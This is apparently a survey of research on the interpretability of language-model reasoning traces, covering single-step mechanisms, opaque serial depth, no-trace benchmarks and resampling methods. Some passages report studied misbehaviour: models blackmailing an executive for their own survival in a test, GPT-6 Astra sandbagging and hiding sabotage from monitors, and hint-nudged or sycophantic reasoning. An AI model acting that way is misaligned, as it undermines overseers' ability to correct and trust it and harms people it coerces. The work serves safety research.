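Like an automaton, the network also relies mainly on the latest state in the trace to compute the next one. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers put errors into earlier states but left the latest one correct, and fell to 1.7% when they made the latest state wrong. Training on traces with such errors raised that figure to 89.6%, apparently because the network learned to recover the correct state from earlier computation that it hadn't written down. This made the network more reliable but its trace less informative, because the written state no longer determined the next one.

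An automaton can process input of any length, but this network's accuracy drops sharply beyond the lengths it was trained on. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, it got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. Zhang and colleagues call the learned algorithm robust, and it does withstand some kinds of noise, but it describes the network only near the lengths used in training.

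### Several routes to the same token

In larger models trained on general text, a step usually involves several mechanisms working together. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures, so that the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. For example, given that lempuses are tumpuses, that tumpuses are bright and that Max is a lempus, the model had to work out in writing whether Max is bright. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts, in each of which the model chose a fact, copied it or drew an inference.

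Researchers found that the heads they had picked out for inference also handled choosing and copying. They had expected each activity to have its own circuit. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of its original accuracy. The heads that write the next token are all in the second half of the network, and several of them write the same token at once.

Some of these heads take the token from the question, some from the trace so far, and some from the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The mix depends on whether the model is inferring, which draws on the trace, or copying, which draws on the question. The heads that read the worked examples can be right only by luck, because the same invented words play different roles in those examples.

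*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises this result as a shortcut running in parallel with the step-by-step procedure. That slightly overstates the evidence, since a head that attends to the question isn't a shortcut if the fact needed for the step appears only there. But parallel routes do make a step harder to explain. If two routes produce the same token, removing either one may change nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The explanation also has to cover which route determines the token when the two support different ones.

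Most patching experiments look at one position in the text, but the computation behind a trace is spread over many. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to follow the effect along the trace. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, twice on each of 32 short word problems, once with a written trace and once without. For every token of the trace, they took the output of one attention head and inserted it into the run without a trace, just after the words "The answer is". They then measured how far this moved the model's prediction towards the one it made with a trace.

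No single head changed the prediction much, but inserting the outputs of the most effective heads together shifted it clearly towards the one made with a trace. Outputs from a different problem caused a weaker shift, so the heads carry something more general than the numbers in the question. Random values did not have this effect.

They then switched off the heads they had selected. On a test of only 32 problems, accuracy with a trace fell from 65.63% (21 correct) to zero, compared with 37.50% (12 correct) when they switched off randomly chosen heads. But switching off another set of heads, selected for their response to random values, also cut accuracy, to 12.50% (4 correct) in one version of the test. Without the first set of heads, the model also did worse at plain arithmetic, lost track of where to put its answer and mixed up the question with the worked example. Dura and colleagues therefore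 describe these heads as supporting several overlapping functions, and don't claim to have isolated a circuit for reasoning.

### How much of a reasoning model does this describe?

The neat results and the untidy ones come from different kinds of model:

| Study | Model | Training | Text before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Four models, up to 70 billion parameters | General text | None |
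| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | General text, then work as an assistant | None for 36 + 59 |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 layers, 1.2 million parameters | Paths in trees | None beyond the path itself |
| Cabannes and colleagues | 2 layers | Copying, parity and a similar task | Up to 32 running results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar to GPT-2 | Tracking a state | One state per move |
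| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | General text | A few short sentences |
| Dura and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | General text | A short worked solution |

"A bag of heuristics" probably describes some of the steps a large reasoning model takes. When such a model writes "226 − 68 =" in the middle of a trace, its next step is almost the same task that Nikankin and colleagues studied. But reasoning models have had further training, which can change the mechanism. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which pretrained models guessed from surface plausibility when the prompt contained distracting facts. After fine-tuning, the models looked up the intermediate facts in order instead. Nobody has checked whether rewarding models for correct answers changes their arithmetic in a similar way.

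The phrase also leaves out half of what happens in an arithmetic step. In the studies of Nikankin, Cabannes and Zhang, attention fetches a few items from the text and feed-forward neurons look up what follows from them. The fetching is simple and easy to describe. Most of the length of the explanation comes from the lookup, and that is where the heuristics are. (In the tree-search network, attention does the searching as well, so the pattern isn't universal.)

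In both the automaton and the bag of heuristics, many neurons each cover some of the possible inputs and together raise the score of one answer. The automaton has to cover only 3,600 pairs and does so almost perfectly, while Llama 3's heuristics have to cover half a million additions and make mistakes. This suggests that a trace helps by keeping the number of possible inputs at each step small enough for the neurons to cover them all. No experiment has tested this idea in a large model.

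Most tokens in a real trace are not the results of sums. Much of the procedure in the trace consists of choices about which case to try next, when to check the work and when to give up on an approach. Of the studies covered here, Dutta and colleagues' study of how Llama-2 selects which of a few facts to copy comes closest to examining such choices.

None of the seven studies looked inside a reasoning model. The experiment with gpt-oss-20b, which is a reasoning model, examined only what it wrote. Part of the reason is that the methods for looking inside take a lot of labour or computing time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes their method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Dura and colleagues' patching is automatic, but it takes about 30 seconds of computing for each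 token of the trace, so a trace of 8,000 tokens would take almost three days, even in a model with only half a billion parameters.

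## How much reasoning can one step do without writing anything down?

We can tell that the reasoning in one step is limited without knowing its mechanism, because a transformer's design restricts how many operations it can perform one after another before writing a token. Researchers can test how much a model has learned to do within that limit by making it answer without writing any reasoning first.

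### Depth as a count of operations

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count basic operations to measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without writing anything in the trace. Counting layers would be simpler, but they point out that it is unclear what counts as a layer, and that some layers may do more work in sequence than others.

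One way to measure a network's depth is to imagine rebuilding it as a circuit of small gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It can also apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. The network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table could make a very deep network count as shallow.

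Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points in the computation that are marked as readable. In an ordinary reasoning model, these points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Most of that depth comes from adding up long lists. A gate adds only two numbers, so the circuit adds the list in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so eight numbers take 3 rounds and a thousand take 10.

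Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (one operation) and replaces a negative result with zero (one more). The depth so far is 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in two rounds (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1). This adds 4.
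- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2). This adds 3.

The total is 9. The four neurons in a layer work at the same time, so a wider layer adds depth only by making the next layer's sums longer.

The 9 is an upper bound, and in this case a shallower circuit exists. Once the weights are fixed, the network's output is a piecewise function of a single number, and the definition lets one gate compute any such function. For large networks, finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds are 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

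Some problems seem to require many steps in sequence, no matter how much a network computes in parallel. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve certain planning problems that an ordinary sequential program solves quickly. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass.

### Which points count as readable?

The definition works only if someone decides which points are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the research organisation Redwood Research, propose a test for this. A point in the computation passes if it meets three conditions:

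- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs are only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has since changed the model to treat those tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

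Ordinary further training does not change a model's measured depth, even if it makes the trace hard to read, so developers can work out the depth before they train the model. But the test checks where the tokens came from, so a garbled trace still passes. If a model learned a private code during ordinary training, like the Catalan machine that added ten to every number, its measured depth would stay the same, but readers would need a longer key to decode its trace.

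Sheffield and colleagues also use more powerful gates, which lowers the counts. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero. In an earlier version of the work from September 2026, Redwood Research counts 73 operations for each of the 22 layers in the smallest Gemma 3 model that attend only to recent text, 79 for each of the four layers that attend to all of it, and 32 for choosing the output token. The total is 1,954, compared with 4,490 under the older definition, so depths are comparable only if they are counted with the same gates.

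For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". The first term covers four long sums over the vectors in each layer, and the second covers attention's sum over the text. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations.

When a model with 60 layers and vectors of length 8,192 (2¹³) processes a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has a depth of 4 · 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole pass has a depth of 60 · 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 to this total, doubling the length of the vectors adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

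Developers have mostly not made models much deeper. Redwood Research finds that, among open models, depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters (those used for each token) to the power of 0.26, so a model with ten times as many is about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers split it between parameters and data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. Designs that pass activation vectors instead of text from one step to the next could increase depth much faster.

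### What depth leaves out

Depth limits how many operations a forward pass can do in sequence, but barely limits how many it can do in parallel. For example, adding up one number from each of 131,072 positions takes 131,071 additions, but only 17 rounds if each round adds pairs in parallel. A forward pass over a long text can therefore do a great deal of unwritten computation in few sequential steps.

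Depth also doesn't measure what a model has learned. The formula uses only the network's dimensions, so it gives the same result for a trained model as for one with random weights. Each operation in the chain of 5,160 is only something like a single addition, and a useful step can take many of them. Finding one parent node took a whole layer in the tree-search network of Brinkmann and colleagues, and recalling a fact may take several. In the 60-layer example, each layer has a depth of 86.

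The count can also include operations that contribute nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has 61 layers, and each layer twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The routine uses no learned parameters, but each run adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its own definition.

### Mathematics without a trace

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, directly measured how well models solve competition mathematics without a trace. The 907 problems came mainly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests, and most need little beyond basic algebra. Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of their problems right without a trace, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

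Each prompt included ten other problems with answers but no reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply with "Answer:", so it had to give the answer immediately. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems this way. When Greenblatt let it reason in writing, it solved about 91%.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens, which are unrelated to the problem. Opus 4.5 solved 51% of the problems when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each one. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. An improvement this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

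The filler probably helps because each extra token gives the network another position to compute in, and attention can then collect the results at the last position. The filler can't record intermediate results, because Greenblatt wrote it in advance. The extra positions let the network do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence, since every position has the same number of layers and no result can return to the early layers as text.

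The results barely changed when the prompt described the filler as a distraction that would help the model forget the problem, instead of as extra space to process it. This suggests that the filler didn't help just because the prompt encouraged the model to try harder. Dummy Latin text worked as well as counting, and rows of dots nearly as well. Models released before 2024 could not use filler unless researchers trained them to.

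These problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and extra tokens seemed to help particularly with arithmetic. Models may therefore use the extra tokens only to calculate more reliably, so the gain doesn't show that the tokens help them work out how to solve a problem.

In a separate analysis, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 has a "time horizon" of about 3.5 minutes without a written trace, meaning it solves about half of the problems that take a strong high-school contestant that long. The figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need. The time horizon measures how difficult the problems are for people, not how many steps the model takes.

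### Chains of facts

Competition problems mix serial and parallel work. To isolate the serial part, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall the age before it can look up the element. Each lookup is a "hop". Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

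| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler tokens. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini's results are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

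A related test shows how much harder serial recall is than parallel recall. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked for the sum of two facts, which a model can recall in parallel, but 7.3% of the time when asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The final lookup is easy on its own, but it can't begin until the model has computed the sum.

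The networks are deep enough for more hops, at least when the prompt contains the facts. When Greenblatt supplied the facts as tables and repeated the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Matching entries in a table is simpler than recalling a fact, so more matches may fit into one pass.

Whether a model can combine two facts without a trace also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without a trace, the models could not combine two invented facts, but with the same network depth they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

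### GPT-6 Astra

These results were soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 77% of Greenblatt's problems without a trace, compared with 39% for the older GPT-5.5, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score by 12 percentage points.

The researchers behind that estimate ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to fit a time horizon. The median estimate was 7.2 hours, with no upper limit. They therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. A commenter objected that the upper end of the range depends on this assumption, and thought it more accurate to say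 that Astra's horizon is probably above eight minutes. The researchers had forecast, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

Astra's performance also varied widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. It was perfect at arithmetic and at following up to ten lookups, but it solved only 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of those based on KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues. Solving such puzzles often involves trying an entry and following its consequences, which is serial work. Astra's time horizon also falls to between one and two minutes if we require 80% success instead of 50%.

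Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, tested the serial part with 24 newly written prompts. One group of questions leads along a single chain, from Einstein's birth city to the longest river that flows through it, then to the last capital on that river, the inventor after whom its airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally the element with that atomic number. Starting further along the chain leaves fewer hops:

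| Question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 50 attempts, and Subramani describes the study as unsystematic. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt. Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is two or three.

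Depth does not explain a jump of this size. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 rarely managed two hops. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. Subramani suspects the arrangement of the layers matters more than their number, since Astra reportedly runs some of them more than once for each token.

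The change affects monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed within innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

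### The step's share on easy and hard tasks

On easy tasks, a single step can do nearly all the reasoning. Opus 4.5 solves 51% of the competition problems without a trace and 91% with one. If the problems it solves with a trace include all those it solves without one, then 56% of the problems it can solve need no trace. With filler, Astra solves almost 90% of the whole set. When such a model writes a trace for one of these problems, the trace may be unnecessary. If it is, an explanation of the answer has to come from the step rules.

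On hard tasks, the share of the reasoning that one step can do is limited. Suppose a task requires a chain of one million dependent operations and has no shallower solution. The 60-layer model can perform at most 5,160 of them between one token and the next, so the chain has to pass through at least 193 written tokens, though a real trace may contain thousands.

This guarantees only that some of the work passes through the text. Between two tokens, a model like Astra may do several lookups or a calculation that would take a person minutes. The trace of a hard problem can therefore leave out many intermediate results, like the list from the Catalan function that wrote down every second number. The step rules for such a model must cover short procedures as well as single heuristics. As models get better at answering without a trace, they can do more of the procedure within a step and write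 down less of it.

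## How can a single written trace be analysed?

Even when the reasoning has to pass through the text, reading the text doesn't show which parts of it led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. It led the model to a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

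To find such differences, researchers first have to divide the trace into parts. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) divides it into sentences. A sentence usually makes one point, whereas a paragraph can mix several steps. A trace also has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, so running an experiment on each sentence is more practical than running one on each token.

### Replacing one sentence at a time

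Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

They measured the importance of a sentence as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence.
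2. Let the model continue from there to an answer, 100 times. Each continuation, called a rollout, starts with a replacement sentence.
3. Keep only the rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning from the original.
4. Put the original sentence back and let the model continue from there 100 times.
5. Compare the answers in the two sets of rollouts.

In the third step, a small language model turns each sentence into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower if they don't. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. Bogdan and colleagues chose this threshold because it was the median similarity across all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different.

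The formula for importance is

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

S is the original sentence, T is its replacement, and T ≉ S means that the two differ in meaning. A′ stands for the answers after a replacement and A for the answers with the original in place. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is a sum over all possible answers a:

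D_KL[ P ‖ Q ] = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 30% of rollouts without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 · log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58 with natural logarithms. A sentence that doesn't change the distribution of answers scores zero.

Earlier researchers often stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations ranked as the most important sentences. But this test gives a plan no credit if the model hasn't carried it out yet. Resampling gives a plan credit for the calculations it leads to, and gives the calculations little, because the model would have done them anyway once it had the plan.

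By this measure, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack. They scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern.

The same rollouts show how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence similar to the later one appears when the earlier one is present and when it isn't. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Its plan to count the 4s in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Adding up the 4s to get 187 made a later recheck of the hundreds place 22 points less likely.

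### Links through attention

Resampling uses only the model's text. Bogdan and colleagues also measured attention inside the network, recording how much each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Most attention heads spread their attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. They identified these heads by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Heads that had high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half too (correlation 0.67).

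Receiver heads attend most to plans, doubts and checks, and very little to calculations. To test whether these heads matter, the researchers switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they chose other heads, mostly at random, from the same layers. When they switched off only 256 heads, accuracy was 49% and 53% respectively, too close to tell apart. Receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than others, but the model's reasoning doesn't depend on only a few of them.

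High attention doesn't prove that one sentence influences another. In a further experiment, the researchers blocked all attention from later tokens to one sentence, in every layer, and measured how much the probabilities of the later tokens changed. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas resampling also picks up effects that pass through other sentences. The two methods' results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, the methods could disagree considerably about any single link. Blocking attention also creates conditions that didn't occur in the network's training, which may distort the result.

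### From 20 bits to 19

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 20 for five digits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues analyse, the model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. Its chance of ending with the right answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal and work out the bits from there. A reader might well pick sentence 12 as the turning point, because the possibility that a leading zero affects the count already appears there.

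Bogdan and colleagues list five of the model's replacements for sentence 13. The model got the right answer after deciding to convert the number to decimal first, and after deciding to convert it "step by step". It got the wrong answer after the other three, including one in which it began by writing the first digit as 0110.

The model then carries out the new plan:

6·16⁴ + 6·16³ + 6·16² + 6·16 + 6 = 419,430

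This lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the number has 19 bits. The model writes that this conflicts with its earlier answer, then repeats the whole conversion and gets the same result. In sentence 66, it writes that leading zeros may explain the difference. The next few sentences still express doubt, but from then on every rollout ends with 19.

Blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decides to check its first answer, markedly affected sentence 43, where it restates the new answer of 19, and sentence 66, where it explains the conflict. Blocking attention to sentence 32, which gives the decimal value, affected the sentences where the model starts and finishes rechecking that value. The receiver heads attend to sentences that begin or end a block of work.

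These links outline the procedure in this trace: a quick guess, a second method, a conflict, a check and a resolution. The outline belongs to the choice rules in the sum for explanation length. It doesn't cover the step rules, such as how the network multiplies 6 by 65,536. Finding out whether the model generally works this way takes more than one trace.

### One trace is one sample

A model that samples its tokens could have written many other traces for the same problem. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace can't support causal claims, because such claims compare what the model did with what it would have done otherwise.

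In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model decides whether to interview job candidates. After writing "Therefore, the answer is no", the model answers no 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the model was already likely to answer no. A remark that the question is only whether to interview the candidate has a much larger effect, raising the rate of yes answers by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé.

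Resampling once at each sentence can also miss a cause. If the model restates the removed idea three sentences later, the removal seems to make no difference even if the idea is decisive. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience. They remove the sentence, resample, and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. The resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives. They then compute importance with the same divergence as before, but use only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

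Macar and colleagues applied this to a test in which a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe it that afternoon. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences that state a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences were harder to remove and had larger effects. The original measure had scored all kinds of sentence about equally.

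The rollouts give no evidence that the survival sentences drove the blackmail, although a reader could naturally take those sentences as its motive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't rule out that the network represents such a motive without writing it down.

They also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that express doubt or raise ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote or took from other traces had almost no effect on average. When they resampled until the model produced a suitable sentence itself, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence stopped blackmail altogether. Tests that plant errors in a trace may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its text. This pattern may not hold in mathematics, where the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 9% of handwritten insertions, compared with 32% of those it had produced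 itself.

### Hints as many small nudges

Macar and colleagues applied the same approach to traces that leave out something that influenced the answer. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. On 40 questions, the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each of these questions, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

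They then placed the first sentence of that trace after the same question without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The method resembles activation patching, except that it transplants text.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often. Some increase was inevitable because they had chosen traces that ended in that answer, but the increase was usually gradual instead of a jump at one sentence. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and point out that there may be no single false sentence for a reader to catch. Explaining such a trace requires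 a rule for how the model's choices depend on the hint, and nobody could find that rule by reading the trace alone.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) found more concentrated effects. It used more than 10,000 rollouts to look for sentences that lock a model into agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these sentences cluster in the first 5% to 15% of the trace, although agreement continues to build after that. Correct reasoning depends less on individual sentences.

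Both findings may be right, because Macar and colleagues chose traces that never mention the hint, while many of Duszenko's anchors refer openly to the user or the suggested answer. When a model writes early on that the user is probably correct, that statement gives it a reason to agree for the rest of the trace.

### Predicting importance from activations

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens requires 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is about half as long as the trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens to explain it. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for studying traces afterwards than for monitoring a model as it works.

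Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 study, trains probes to predict the importance scores that resampling would give. Resampling takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt, but a trained probe needs only the activations from the trace itself, which reduces the computation by many orders of magnitude. Rollouts are still needed to provide the probes' training examples. Duszenko's probes told sycophantic anchors from anchors of correct reasoning with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four models, accuracy ranged from 74% to 85%.

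In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect a different kind of importance. They count a step as important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. For five reasoning models, they took correct traces to problems that the models rarely solved without a trace, and deleted steps as long as the model could still reach the right answer from the remaining text. Between 18% and 31% of the steps remained, excluding any written after the model had enough to answer.

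The probes could tell important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The probes used activations from the step itself, which can't depend on later text, so the information about a step's importance is present before the model writes anything that relies on that step.

These results probably overstate how well a probe would do on a whole trace, because the researchers left the borderline steps out of the test. They also used the network's own gradients to decide which steps to delete. This might favour probes over a reader of the text, though the researchers ran a control with other labels to check.

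*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* treats its probes' success as a sign that importance is a real property of the model's computation. This slightly overstates the result, because a probe can pick up patterns in the activations that the model doesn't use. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, even probes on a network with random weights did better than chance.

Text alone seems to carry less of the signal. Du and colleagues trained models to find the steps that shift the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In one small model with its reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps did. The trained models reached about half of the best score that noise in the data allowed when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right.

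Other methods also save computing time. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) estimates how much each part of a trace contributes to later text, using a number of forward passes proportional to the number of parts. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect when a model has settled on an answer, which often happens in a single step. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

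### Noise, similarity and overlapping causes

Estimates from 100 rollouts are still noisy. If the true chance of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 100 rollouts is typically off by 5 percentage points, and an estimate from the roughly 50 that pass the filter is typically off by 7. In a trace of 144 sentences with no effect on the answer, about three would still appear to shift its chance by 20 points or more. Averages over many sentences, such as the finding about plans, are therefore more reliable than claims about one sentence. Du and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for shifts that last over the following steps.

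The test for a different meaning is also crude. Two calculations that differ in one digit may get a high similarity score, even if that digit decides the answer. When the context largely determines what the model writes next, few replacements count as different, and the estimate becomes unreliable. Bogdan and colleagues warn of this when fewer than about ten replacements count as different.

Du and colleagues add that the divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. They use a simpler measure, called advantage:

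advantage = (chance of the answer after the step) − (chance before it)

In the geometry problem, the remark about point A has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Neither measure deals well with overlapping causes. Suppose a strong model is evaluating a long logical expression and can reach the right answer from any point in its trace. Du and colleagues note that a step which works out part of the expression then has an advantage of zero, even though the answer logically depends on it, because the model would have written that step or an equivalent one anyway. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that such alternatives are common. It compares continuing from a point in a trace with starting again, using the same total amount of computing. The trace contained a point worth more than a fresh start in only 1 of 178 comparisons.

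Which sentences seem to matter therefore depends on the measure. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) hides a stretch of text and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. By that test, chains of calculation are critical, because the model can't redo them. Resampling lets the model redo them, so plans score higher. The answer may still depend on a sentence with a low resampling score. Checking this requires a test that changes the text without letting the model repair it.

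## Does the answer depend on what the trace says?

A trace can fail as an explanation because its text has no effect on the answer, because it leaves out something that did affect the answer, or because the model uses the words differently from the way people read them. One failure doesn't imply another. For example, the Catalan machines that skipped numbers or added ten to them relied completely on lists that would mislead a reader. Researchers therefore use different tests for each failure.

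### Planting an error

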